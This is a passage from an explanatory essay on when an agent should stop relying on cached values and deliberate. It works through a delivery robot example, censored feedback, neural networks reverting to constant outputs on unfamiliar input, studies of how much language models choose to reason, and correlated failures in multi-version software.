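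A designer could give each junction its own estimate, but the robot would then have few samples for the quiet junction. Gains from deliberation are hard to estimate from small samples because they tend to be large but infrequent. At the original junction, where the station has a one-in-ten chance of being closed, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) that the first six checks all find it open, leaving the robot with an average of −0.2 when the true value is 0.5. At a junction the robot reaches once a year, those six checks take six years. It needs only one trip to an open station to learn that the detour is worth 8.

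This argument assumes that the robot computes the deliberation estimate by averaging results. The robot might instead store the chance of a closure and the points at stake, and multiply them. It would still need to learn the chance of a closure, which is the hard part, but it could do so from any station it passes.

### What a small network learns to ignore

An experiment on probability judgements gives some direct evidence that people's stored shortcuts adapt to the questions they usually face. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that the brain has a network that maps a question straight to an answer, instead of working out each probability afresh from Bayes' rule. On this account, the network has limited capacity and learns to be accurate on average over the questions it receives, so it answers frequent questions better than rare ones.

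In the standard question, someone draws a ball from one of two urns, and the task is to judge which urn it came from. The *prior* is the chance that the person picked the left urn, and the *likelihood* is how strongly the ball's colour points to one urn. Bayes' rule gives both their full weight. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) includes a study that simulated a small neural network trained on questions of this type. With only two units in its middle layer, the network gave too little weight to both sources, as people in earlier experiments generally had. With eight units, its answers were almost exactly right. When 90 per cent of the two-unit network's training questions contained evidence that barely favoured either urn, it learned to give moderate answers, between roughly 27 and 73 per cent, even where the correct answer was close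 to certainty.

The experiment on people changed the mix of questions directly. In each trial, the 201 online participants saw a wheel of fortune that picked one of two urns, saw a ball drawn from that urn, and judged which urn it came from. They played ten blocks of ten trials. In the first eight blocks, one group had informative wheels, which favoured one urn with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and urns with nearly the same contents. The other group had wheels close to even and urns with clearly different contents. Both groups then faced the same two test blocks.

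| Group | Weight on the prior | Weight on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People trained with informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| People trained with informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Networks trained with informative wheels | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Networks trained with informative urns | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A weight of 1 would match Bayes' rule. Each group gave more weight to the source that had been informative during training, although both groups answered the same test questions. Training changed people's weights by 0.10 and 0.22, much less than the change of about 0.5 in the networks' weights.

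Participants in the experiment answered probability questions and never had to decide whether to think harder. The experiment also varied which evidence was useful, without making particular situations common or rare. It bears on the deliberation estimate by analogy, because a stored shortcut with limited capacity fits the questions it was learned from. The simulations also show that the analogy depends on this limit, since the larger network barely erred.

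Another simulation by Dasgupta suggests how the robot's deliberation estimate could fail. In a well-known problem, people judge the colour of a taxi from a witness's report, and they tend to neglect how common taxis of each colour are. They neglect this proportion less when they answer the question with two different proportions. The small network behaved in the same way. When the proportion never changed during training, the network learned to ignore it altogether, because a constant input doesn't help to tell one question from another. Dasgupta calls this an extreme case, chosen for illustration. Now suppose the robot passes nearly all its junctions every day. "Days since last visit" is almost always 1, so the deliberation estimate gives it little or no weight. The estimate may then fail to prompt a check at a junction the robot last saw a year ago, even though the long gap is a reason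 to make one.

### How a wrong "not worth it" survives

The robot has little data in rarely visited states, and not every visit adds more. It learns what a check would have revealed only if it checks, so its feedback on the deliberation estimate is *censored*, meaning that it gets none when it doesn't check.

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, after the grower who can find out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) states the protocol formally. In each round, the learner predicts 1 or 0 for a case. It receives the true label if it predicted 1 and records a star instead if it predicted 0. For the robot, a 1 means "worth checking". When it wrongly predicts 1, it loses 0.2 points but corrects the error, since it sees that the station was open. When it wrongly predicts 0, it records only a star and doesn't find out that it was wrong.

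Suppose the robot starts with a correct estimate of 0.5 at a junction it passes every day, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each outcome. Every check that finds the station open pulls the estimate towards −0.2. After twelve such checks in a row, the estimate falls below zero and the robot stops checking. The chance that the first twelve checks all find the station open is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. If any of them finds a closure, the estimate jumps and the robot keeps checking. But even from the highest possible estimate, 6.8, 34 checks in a row without a closure are enough to stop it, and any given 34 checks have a 2.8 per cent chance of going that way. The robot is therefore certain to stop eventually. It then gets no new data, so the estimate stays below zero even though a check is still worth half a point a day.

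The loop can also form in frequently visited states. It closes soonest at the busy junction, where twelve checks take twelve days instead of twelve years. The quiet junction is more likely to inherit a negative estimate from the busy ones, through whatever features they share.

Occasional random checks give the deliberation estimate new data, but they seldom happen in rarely visited states. If the robot checks on 5 per cent of its visits regardless of the estimate, it gets a sample on average every 20 days at the daily junction and every 20 years at the yearly one. The formula for slow learning gave the average share of the latest change's error still in a cached value as c/(c + ap), where c is the rate of changes, p the rate of visits and a the learning rate. For a deliberation estimate that learns on a fraction d of visits, the share becomes c/(c + adp). The table uses one change in 10,000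 steps as c for both estimates, 0.1 as a and 0.05 as d.

| Average gap between visits | Error still in the cached value | Error still in the deliberation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9% | 67% |
| 1,000 steps | 50% | 95% |
| 10,000 steps | 91% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 steps | 99% | 99.95% |

On these assumptions, the deliberation estimate is worst in rare states, as the premise requires, but it is poor nearly everywhere, so where joint failures occur depends mostly on where the cached values are wrong.

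The robot's feedback is less censored than the apple grower's. If it skips a check and the station has shut, it arrives at a locked gate and gets −2 where it expected 8. Whether it then learns to check next time depends on how it learns. Suppose it predicts w₀ points for a trip without a check and w₀ + v for a trip with one, where v is its deliberation estimate. Nine unchecked trips have brought 8 points each, and its checked trips, on which the station was always open, have brought 7.8 each. So w₀ is 8 and v is −0.2. On the tenth unchecked trip, it finds the gate locked.

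- A robot that runs a regression on all its trips lowers w₀ to the new average for unchecked trips, 7.0. Its checked trips still average 7.8, so v rises to 0.8 and the robot starts checking.
- A robot that adjusts only the weights in use on that trip lowers w₀ by a tenth of the surprise, also to 7.0. It did not check, so v stays at −0.2. It now expects 6.8 points from a trip with a check and carries on without one.

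The Learned Value of Control model estimates the value of control by regression. Accordingly, Lieder and colleagues predict that people will exert more control after an automatic response has done worse than expected. For this type of learner, a bad mistake partly makes up for the missing data, but at a junction the robot sees once a year, the next chance to learn comes a year later.

The robot gets no such lesson when the cached value is too low. For example, if the station reopens after four wasted trips have taught the robot to drive on, a check would be worth 8 − 5 − 0.2 = 2.8 points. But driving on brings the 5 points the robot expects, so it sees no reason to check. The low cached value keeps it from trying the detour and the low deliberation estimate keeps it from consulting the list, so it gets no evidence that would correct either one.

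Something similar might explain why nine of the 39 participants in a study by Jain and colleagues started badly and did not significantly improve over 31 problems. Their average score moved from −6.1 points to −1.5, while the five who started badly and did improve went from −14.7 to 39.8. Acting without any planning was a common strategy, and someone who never clicks doesn't learn what clicking is worth. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and the nine may simply not have been trying.

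*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner can overcome censored feedback in some problems. Any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every answer and some rule in the class is always right, is still learnable with apple-tasting feedback, even if the learner makes no random choices. The robot's problem is harder because stations shut by chance, so no rule based on the robot's features is always right.

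In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), a learner trains a classifier to predict when a heuristic labelling rule will disagree with an expert, and consults the expert when it predicts a disagreement. Those consultations alone would never reveal a disagreement the classifier failed to predict, so the learner also consults the expert on a random selection of the other cases. Because some of the rule's labels are much more common than others, the method counts errors separately for each label, so that results on common labels don't hide errors on rare ones.

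### How much the estimate really has to learn

The premise is weaker if the deliberation estimate is easier to learn than the cached values. The robot needs three fairly accurate numbers to choose well at a junction, but to decide whether to check, it only needs to know whether the value of computation is positive or negative. Suppose a station has a 1 per cent chance of shutting each day and the robot has visited junctions at gaps of one to five days. At those gaps, a check is worth between −0.13 and 0.14 points. If the robot fits a straight line to these results and extends it to a junction it last saw 365 days ago, it predicts a benefit of about 25 points. The true benefit is 6.6 points, because the chance of a closure can't exceed 100 per cent. The prediction is nearly four times too high, but the robot still correctly decides to check.

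The animal experiment suggests that people's sense of when to make an effort transfers in this way. Participants named the animal in a picture while ignoring an animal name printed over it. For some species the name usually matched the picture, and for others it usually didn't. When shown new pictures, participants handled mismatches faster for the species that had usually been mismatched, so the species alone was enough to prompt the effort.

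Transfer can also mislead. Lieder and colleagues describe a later experiment in which participants learned that naming the ink colour paid off for certain colours, and separately that it paid off for certain words. In the test, it paid off if either the colour or the word was one of those, but not if both were. People still named the colour when both were, although that took more effort and earned less. They had added the effects of the two features, but their training had not included the combination, and there the effects didn't add up. The robot's straight line would fail in the same way if, say, stations on remote lanes never shut because nobody runs them for profit.

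An agent that tracks its own uncertainty can also learn by experimenting where it knows little. Suppose the Learned Value of Control model's estimate for checking is −0.1. If the standard deviation of that estimate is 0.1, the average of two draws is above zero about 8 per cent of the time, so the robot sometimes checks and learns. If the standard deviation is 0.02, it practically never does. The more features a rare state shares with common ones, the lower the model's uncertainty about it, and the less the robot explores there. The model also assumes that the world stays the same, so under a simple regression its uncertainty shrinks with experience even when the old results no longer apply.

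People may use even simpler rules. In the route-planning task, the stopping rule that best described the largest group of participants, 18 of 39, had only two parameters. The more the best path found so far exceeded some target, the more likely they were to stop planning and act. Such a rule needs very little training and applies in any state. But its input is the agent's current estimate of its best option, and at the junction where the station has shut, that estimate is 8, which is high enough to favor acting without further planning.

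The metacontroller may also get more varied training than any single set of values. An agent can learn something about when thinking helps from every task it performs, but it can learn the value of a detour only on that detour. Language models are the clearest case, because one network decides how much to reason across thousands of kinds of problem. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AdaptThink, a training method that teaches a model to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly. The method samples both options in a balanced way, which removes the censoring during training for the kinds of problem in the training set. Some agents also seem to learn to recognise unfamiliar input. *When to Plan* (2026) reports this of a metacontroller that mixes quick reactions with planning.

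Even a rule against thinking may not hold. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three language models of different sizes with their reasoning mode switched off, and tracked them on 90 competition mathematics problems. As accuracy rose, the answers grew longer and more reflective. In the largest model, the internal activations moved more than halfway towards the pattern of the reasoning mode. These models can deliberate a little more or a little less, so training could reward small increases one after another. The robot can't increase its deliberation gradually, because it either queries the list or doesn't. The drift also depended on mathematics problems that repeatedly rewarded extra thought, and a state that comes up once in 100,000 steps can reward it only very rarely.

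## Whether the error runs towards too little deliberation

If the deliberation estimate is too high, the robot needlessly queries the list of open stations and loses 0.2 points, but if it is too low, the robot may drive to a locked gate and lose 7. Censored feedback lets estimates that are too low last longer than those that are too high, but it does not explain why the estimate would be too low in a state the agent has rarely met. The strongest argument that it will be too low is based on how neural networks respond to *unfamiliar input*, meaning input unlike their training data.

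### The best constant answer

Machine-learning researchers have generally expected networks to fail erratically, often with high confidence, on inputs unlike their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards one fixed value, close to the constant answer that would give the lowest average error on the training data.

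The best constant depends on the *loss*, the formula used to measure a network's errors during training. With squared error, the best constant is the average of the training values. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one of Amazon reviews. They tested artificial shifts, such as blurring photographs of faces, and natural ones, such as giving sketches to a network trained on photographs, or skin images from another country to a network trained on skin images from one group of patients. They used cross-entropy for choosing a class, squared error for predicting the reward of each possible answer, and a third loss for predicting a number and its uncertainty. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell its items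 from the training items. With all three losses, the easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant.

The networks that predicted an uncertainty predicted a larger one as the input became stranger, as a move towards the best constant requires. This counts against the simpler explanation that outputs shrink towards zero on strange input.

The proposed mechanism has two parts. The first is that signals from an unfamiliar input weaken from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are fixed numbers that do not depend on the input. Training fits the weights to the few directions along which signals from the training data mostly lie. Signals from an unfamiliar input lie largely outside those directions, so each multiplication shrinks them, and the biases determine most of the output. The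 second part is that these biases add up to roughly the best constant. Kang and colleagues checked this by computing what a trained network would output if the signal near its end were zero. They also proved versions of both parts for simplified networks, although the second proof gives the best constant only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole set.

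The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the outputs moved further from the constant, even though the altered images were less like the training data. The internal signals grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because the alterations brought them into line with the weights. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when the faces were blurred, but moved away from it when they were speckled with noise, giving higher ages for noisier faces. Training had possibly linked uneven texture with wrinkles. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) describes another exception, in which a classifier confidently labels synthetic images that are far from its training data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say when reversion will happen or how far it will go.

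They also studied only networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes another behaviour, in which a network extends the last straight piece of the function it has learned, so its output grows without limit. A metacontroller that reads a camera image may therefore revert to a constant, while one that reads only the battery charge and the days since the last visit may not. The robot that fitted a straight line to the days since its last visit was of the latter type, and its estimate came out too high. If the line had sloped downwards, the estimate would have become more and more negative. *Exactness at Inference* also points out that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an output that is visibly growing without limit.

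### What the constant would be for a decision to think

Kang and colleagues did not study agents that decide whether to deliberate, so applying their work to the deliberation estimate is an inference. Suppose that deliberating was worth −1 point in 95 per cent of an agent's training cases and +10 in the other 5 per cent, for an average of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45. If the agent learned its estimate with squared error and the estimate reverts fully to this average, it will be −0.45 in any sufficiently new case, and the agent will act without deliberating. But if deliberating had been worth +10 in 10 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest, the average would be −0.9 + 1 = +0.1, and the agent would deliberate in every such new case.

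The direction of the error thus depends on how often deliberation helped in training. If deliberating gains G points when it helps and loses L when it does not, the constant is positive if deliberating helped in more than L/(G + L) of training cases. Here that threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The direction of the error also depends on what the network learned to predict. If it was trained to minimise absolute rather than squared error, its best constant prediction is the median, which stays at −1 until deliberation is worthwhile in at least half of cases. A classifier that labels each case "think" or "act" reverts to the proportions of the two labels. If it then picks the more likely label, it also acts by default until deliberation is worthwhile in half of cases.

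| Share of training cases in which deliberating paid | Squared error | Absolute error | Classifier's share for "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | −1 | 5% |
| 10% | +0.10 | −1 | 10% |
| 40% | +3.40 | −1 | 40% |
| 60% | +5.60 | +10 | 60% |

At 40 per cent, deliberating is worth 3.4 points on average, yet two of these three agents would skip it in an unfamiliar state.

A negative default is right if unfamiliar states are like the training cases, because always deliberating in them would lose an average of 0.45 points each time. It becomes harmful if deliberation helps much more often in unfamiliar states than it did in training. The staleness formula gives a reason to expect this, since it implies that a rarely visited state is far more likely than an often visited one to have changed since the last visit. If deliberating helps half the time in new states, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5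 × 1 = 4.5 points there, but an agent with a default of −0.45 would act at once and gain none of them.

An agent's default can also change as it gains experience. Early on, its cached values are poor everywhere and deliberation often helps, perhaps in 20 per cent of cases, which makes the constant +1.2. Once its cached values are accurate in the states it knows, deliberation may help in only 3 per cent of cases, which makes the constant −0.67. The agent would then go from deliberating in every new state to deliberating in none, although the new states had not changed. So the argument that an agent deliberates too little is stronger for a well-practised agent than for a novice, provided that the agent's deliberation estimate keeps up with its experience.

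Censored feedback complicates this because the average includes only cases in which the agent deliberated. Suppose deliberating would help in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the agent deliberates in only 100 of the 1,000. If it chooses well enough to include 25 of the 50, deliberation helps in a quarter of its recorded cases, and the average gain is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = +1.75 points. The agent would then deliberate by default in unfamiliar states, even though deliberating loses 0.45 points on average over all 1,000 cases. An agent that chose its 100 cases at random would record an average of about −0.45. Censoring can therefore keep the estimated value of deliberating too low in a particular state while raising the default estimate for unfamiliar states.

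Partial reversion may not be enough to stop the agent deliberating. Suppose deliberating in a new state is worth 10 points, and the network would output 10 if its internal signals did not shrink. If the output moves a fraction s of the way to −0.45, it is 10(1 − s) − 0.45s, which stays positive until s reaches about 96 per cent. So when the benefit is large, the output can stay positive despite a lot of shrinkage. However, this assumes that the remaining signal points the right way, and an agent that has hardly ever been in the state has had little chance to learn the right direction.

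Rare states can also look familiar. A junction that the robot passes once a year may look like any other junction to its camera, and the robot's estimate for it will then be close to its estimate for the common junctions it resembles. If the junction looks strange, the estimate moves towards the average over all training cases, most of which also come from common junctions. In both cases, whether the robot deliberates depends largely on experience at common junctions.

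### Making caution the default

Since the constant depends on the loss, a designer can try to choose a loss whose constant leads to a safe decision. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task in which a program either names the class of an image or abstains. It gets +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network with squared error to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, and the reward for abstaining is 0. As the images became less familiar, the predictions moved towards these averages, so the program abstained more often.

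An ordinary classifier has no such default. It learns which class is correct, and abstaining is never the correct class, so it almost never abstained, however strange the images were. The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images in all four datasets that Kang and colleagues used for this comparison. As the images became stranger, the reward predictor's lead grew. It beat the classifier by much more than it fell short of an ideal program tuned on the test images. Kang and colleagues do not claim that predicting rewards is the best way to decide when to abstain.

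The same method does not transfer directly when deliberation is the cautious option. Abstaining is the default because a blind guess among ten classes is wrong nine times out of ten, whereas a cached value is usually right in the states that make up most of an agent's training. At the busy junction, where the station had only a 1 per cent chance of having shut, checking lost the robot points on average. A network that predicted the reward for each option would revert to acting at once if most of its training came from junctions like that one.

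The designer would have to build the caution in, for example by counting an underestimate of the value of deliberation more heavily than an overestimate. If underestimates count w times as much, the best constant m for the 5 per cent case satisfies

w × 0.05 × (10 − m) = 0.95 × (m + 1)

With w = 1 this gives −0.45 again. The constant is positive when w exceeds 1.9, and with w = 3 it is +0.5, so the agent deliberates in unfamiliar states.

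Giving extra weight to errors of too little deliberation can do a lot of harm in familiar states. If the agent's inputs show when deliberation will help, the extra weight changes little, because there are few errors to weigh. If they do not, the estimated value of deliberating rises to +0.5 in common states too, and the agent loses 0.45 points on average every time it deliberates there. Suppose that one visit in 1,000 is to an unfamiliar state, where deliberating is worth 4.5 points. In the worst case, where the inputs never help, the agent gains 4.5 points on that visit and loses about 450 on the other 999. A cautious default therefore does little harm only if the agent can already recognise the familiar cases in which it need not deliberate.

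### When people stop planning

Experiments on people can separately test the direction of the error, because researchers can make a task harder to plan and see whether people plan more or less. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, did this with 24 adults, 22 of them in a brain scanner. In each trial, participants made two choices in a row to reach a silver, red or blue token. The tokens' cash values were redrawn on every trial, from 1 to 10 cents, which favoured planning.

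The experiment varied two things. The second choice had either two options or four, which set the complexity of the task. A choice led to its usual next state either 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent, which set the uncertainty. Participants did about 400 trials after 100 practice ones, and the conditions changed every few trials. The researchers measured planning by how closely people's choices matched those of an ideal planner who knew the task perfectly. They also fitted 117 versions of a model in which control passes back and forth between planning and cached values:

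dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

P is the probability of planning. Control passes from the cached values to the planner at rate α, which rises when the cached values have been predicting badly. It passes back at rate β, which rises when the planner has been predicting badly. If α and β stay constant, P settles at α/(α + β).

People planned more when the task was more complex, although Kim and colleagues had expected complexity to make them fall back on cached values because there was more to work out. In the version of the model that fitted best, high complexity doubles α. If α and β are both 1, for instance, P rises from a half to two thirds. Uncertainty made people plan less. If it raises β to 4, P falls to a fifth in the simple task and a third in the complex one. Uncertainty also tended to cancel the effect of complexity (p = 0.039 for the interaction in the fitted probabilities of planning). Kim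 and colleagues concluded that people resort to cached values when complexity and uncertainty are both high, because planning is demanding and no longer brings enough extra reward.

This is some evidence that people deliberate too little when a situation is both complicated and hard to predict. Since complexity alone can only raise P in the best-fitting model, the shift away from planning must come from the planner's poor predictions. Rarely visited states are similar in that an agent with little experience of a state will probably have a poor model of it as well as poor cached values. Kim and colleagues also note that with four options people had tried each one fewer times, so their cached values were probably less accurate. People may therefore have relied on cached values in the condition where they were least accurate, which would resemble a joint failure.

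Retreating to cached values probably made people's choices somewhat worse, since in simulations a pure planner chose better than a pure caching learner in all four conditions. But it may not have been a mistake, because the experiment didn't weigh mental effort against better choices, so we can't tell whether people planned too little. The experiment also didn't test rare conditions. Its uncertain condition stayed unpredictable however much experience people had, whereas a lane that the robot sees once a year may be perfectly predictable to a robot that uses it every day. When complexity rose without uncertainty, people planned more, much as rats paused more at the choice points of an unfamiliar maze.

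In the scans, a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked how reliable the two systems' predictions were, and this signal was weaker when the task was complex. If the brain uses the signal to decide when to plan, it may have less information for that decision in complicated situations, although scans of 22 people cannot establish that.

### Language models that choose how long to reason

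Language models that reason in writing before they answer often deliberate too much rather than too little. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use similarly heavy computation on easy and hard questions. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote an average of 1,199 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem on the easiest of five levels of competition mathematics. After training to adjust its effort, the model averaged 619 tokens and still got 95.8 per cent of these problems right.

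The habit of reasoning before every answer can be hard to remove. *Ada-RS* (2026) started from a model that had this habit. Training it on simple pairs of better and worse responses did not reduce how often it reasoned, and training it on example responses cut the reasoning to about half of cases. A method that selected training examples partly for their brevity reduced it much further.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compares models that answer questions about images. The company's own model wrote about 30 tokens per answer and averaged 69.1 per cent across 20 tests, while a reasoning model of the same size wrote 1,284 and averaged 70.4 per cent. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning because the two models had different training data. But a gain of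 about one percentage point from some 40 times as much text suggests that much of the reasoning was unnecessary.

The base-rate calculation could explain this, though none of these papers tests it. If a model trains on hard problems and loses nothing by writing more, L is zero, so the break-even share L/(G + L) is also zero and the best constant choice is to think. A penalty for length raises the break-even share, and a high enough penalty makes answering directly the default.

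Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, saw the default shift towards both more and less deliberation. They trained a small model to begin each response by choosing between short and long reasoning, first on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It always chose long reasoning when correct short answers earned no bonus, and always chose short reasoning when the bonus was too large. A mode with a slight advantage gets chosen more often, which brings it more reinforcement, until the other disappears. The puzzle also gave the model little basis for matching the mode to the problem, because long reasoning solved hardly any problems that short reasoning did not.

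The method worked on competition mathematics, where problems vary more in difficulty. Kassenaar and colleagues gave the model three modes, marked answers in the two brief modes wrong if they ran past a length limit, and added a term that discouraged it from settling on one mode. After training, the model answered 78.2 per cent of held-out problems correctly, down from 79.6 per cent, and wrote 41 per cent less. It used the briefest mode mostly for the easiest problems and long reasoning mostly for the hardest.

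Penalizing length can also make a model think too little. Shim and colleagues compared several methods, all starting from the same small model, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right.

| Model | Problems solved, AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 46.0% | 14,195 |
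| LC-R1, which compresses reasoning | 36.0% | 7,972 |
| AdaptThink, which chooses whether to reason | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think, which also adjusts length to difficulty | 56.0% | 10,236 |

AdaptThink's 1.3-point drop is well within the variation between runs, but LC-R1's ten-point drop is harder to dismiss as noise. AdaptThink and When2Think trained on the same problems, so the 11-point gap between them suggests that AdaptThink's model stopped short on problems where more reasoning would have helped.

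When2Think avoids this by penalising length less on hard problems. A correct answer earns a bonus, and if the model reasons first, the bonus is multiplied by exp(−Tα/τ), where T is the length of the response, τ is the average length of a reference model's attempts at the same problem, and α is 0.9 times the share of those attempts that succeeded. A response of average length keeps 41 per cent of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, and 91 per cent on one that it solves one time in ten. The method therefore needs the reference model's results on every training problem. If a type of problem is missing from the training set, there are no such results, and the model has to apply what it learned from other types.

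None of these studies directly tests rare inputs. They vary the difficulty and subject of the questions but not how often similar questions appeared in training. When2Think's model reasoned on every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, but its training set included AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, so it was already familiar with this kind of problem. Kassenaar and colleagues tested their model on two outside sets of problems on which it had not practised choosing a mode. On school-level word problems it wrote 76 per cent less than the original model. On AIME problems it nearly always chose long reasoning and wrote only 12 per cent less. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a model that had learned to vary its reasoning was tested on graduate-level science questions unlike its training data in format and content. It scored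 higher than the methods it was compared with, and its responses were 51 per cent shorter.

These results count against a general tendency to stop deliberating on new material. But a hard mathematics problem usually looks hard, and a model can learn to reason when a problem looks that way. The junction looks no different when the station is closed, so nothing the robot observes there would prompt it to rethink its stored value.

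A closer test would use questions that look equally easy but appear in training at very different rates. Researchers would change the correct answers to some of them after training and let the model find the new facts if it checks. They could then make the model answer each question with and without reasoning, to measure how much reasoning helped, and compare that with how often it chose to reason. If it skipped reasoning more often than it should on the rare questions but not on the common ones, that would be direct evidence for the premise.

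## How often both estimates fail together, and what it costs

If the cached value and the metacontroller each fail on one or two visits in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, they fail together only a few times in ten thousand visits. But the previous sections gave reasons to think that the errors are related, with both becoming more common as a state becomes rarer.

### Independent in each state, correlated across states

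Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. To make a critical program more reliable, several teams can write it separately, and a computer can run all the versions and go with the majority. The benefit is large if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams do not guarantee this. They let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random have no influence on each other, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². But some inputs are harder than others, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

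P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In their example, two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Failures are independent overall only if the failure probability θ is the same for practically every input.

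The gap is tiny with coins but can be enormous when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 99 per cent of inputs cause no version to fail, and that each of the others causes between 1 and 10 per cent of versions to fail. Under these assumptions, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five versions voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs, it takes seventeen to do as well.

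Those figures were assumptions, but Knight and Leveson measured how often programs fail together in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, and the researchers gave every version the same million random tests. Of these versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two of the tests, eight versions failed. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake without consulting each other. To tell whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One version failed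 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

An agent's two estimates are not two attempts at the same job, so the formula needs a small change. Let e(s) be the chance that the cached value in state s is wrong enough to cause a wrong choice, and m(s) the chance that the metacontroller lets the agent act there without deliberating. "Chance" here means the share of agents with the same design but different histories. If the two errors are independent within each state, the joint failure rate in s is e(s) × m(s). Averaging over states, weighted by visit frequency μ(s), gives

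P(joint failure) = Σ μ(s) e(s) m(s) = ē m̄ + Cov(e, m)

where ē and m̄ are the averages of e and m over all visits. The covariance is the average of (e(s) − ē)(m(s) − m̄), which is positive when the states with unusually poor cached values also tend to have an unusually poor metacontroller.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, introduced this generalisation for teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative, and the versions can then do better than independent ones. The agent's two errors therefore coincide if both rise as visits fall, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

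### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 99 per cent of its visits to common states and 1 per cent to rare ones. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured errors in cached values and errors in the decision to rethink them in the same states.

| | Common states | Rare states | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Cached value is wrong | 1% | 40% | 1.39% |
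| Metacontroller misses a wrong value | 2% | 60% | 2.58% |
| Joint failure | 0.02% | 24% | 0.26% |

Both estimates fail together on 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.26 per cent of visits. This is about seven times the 0.036 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, 1.39 and 2.58 per cent. The difference between the two results is the covariance of the failures. The 1 per cent of visits that are to rare states account for 92 per cent of the joint failures.

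The same gap can mislead anyone who tests the metacontroller separately. If an engineer planted wrong values at randomly chosen visits, the metacontroller would miss 2.58 per cent of them. But real errors are concentrated in the rare states, where it misses errors most often, so it misses nearly 19 per cent of them (0.26/1.39).

The result depends heavily on the metacontroller missing 60 per cent of errors in rare states. If it missed only 2 per cent there, as it does in common states, joint failures would drop to 0.028 per cent of visits with the same cached values. If it missed 2.58 per cent of errors in every state, multiplying the two overall failure rates would give exactly the right joint rate. The argument therefore requires both poor cached values in rare states and a metacontroller that misses a much larger share of errors there than in common ones.

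### When the two errors are linked within a state

The calculation depends on the two errors being independent within any one state. Without that assumption, we can't work out how often both occur in rare states from the 40 and 60 per cent alone. The joint rate there could be anything from zero, if the metacontroller deliberates whenever the value is wrong, to 40 per cent, if it never does so when the value is wrong. Across all visits, the joint rate could be anything from 0.02 to 0.42 per cent.

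Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, showed one way that failures can become linked. Two versions of a program may fail independently on each input at first, but they become more alike if engineers debug both with the same tests. For a given input, the chance that both still fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across possible test sets. The variance matters because a test set that misses the failures on that input tends to leave them in both versions. An agent's experience acts like a shared test set, because its cached value and its deliberation estimate learn from the same few visits. If the station happened to be open on every visit to a quiet junction, both estimates will be too confident in the detour.

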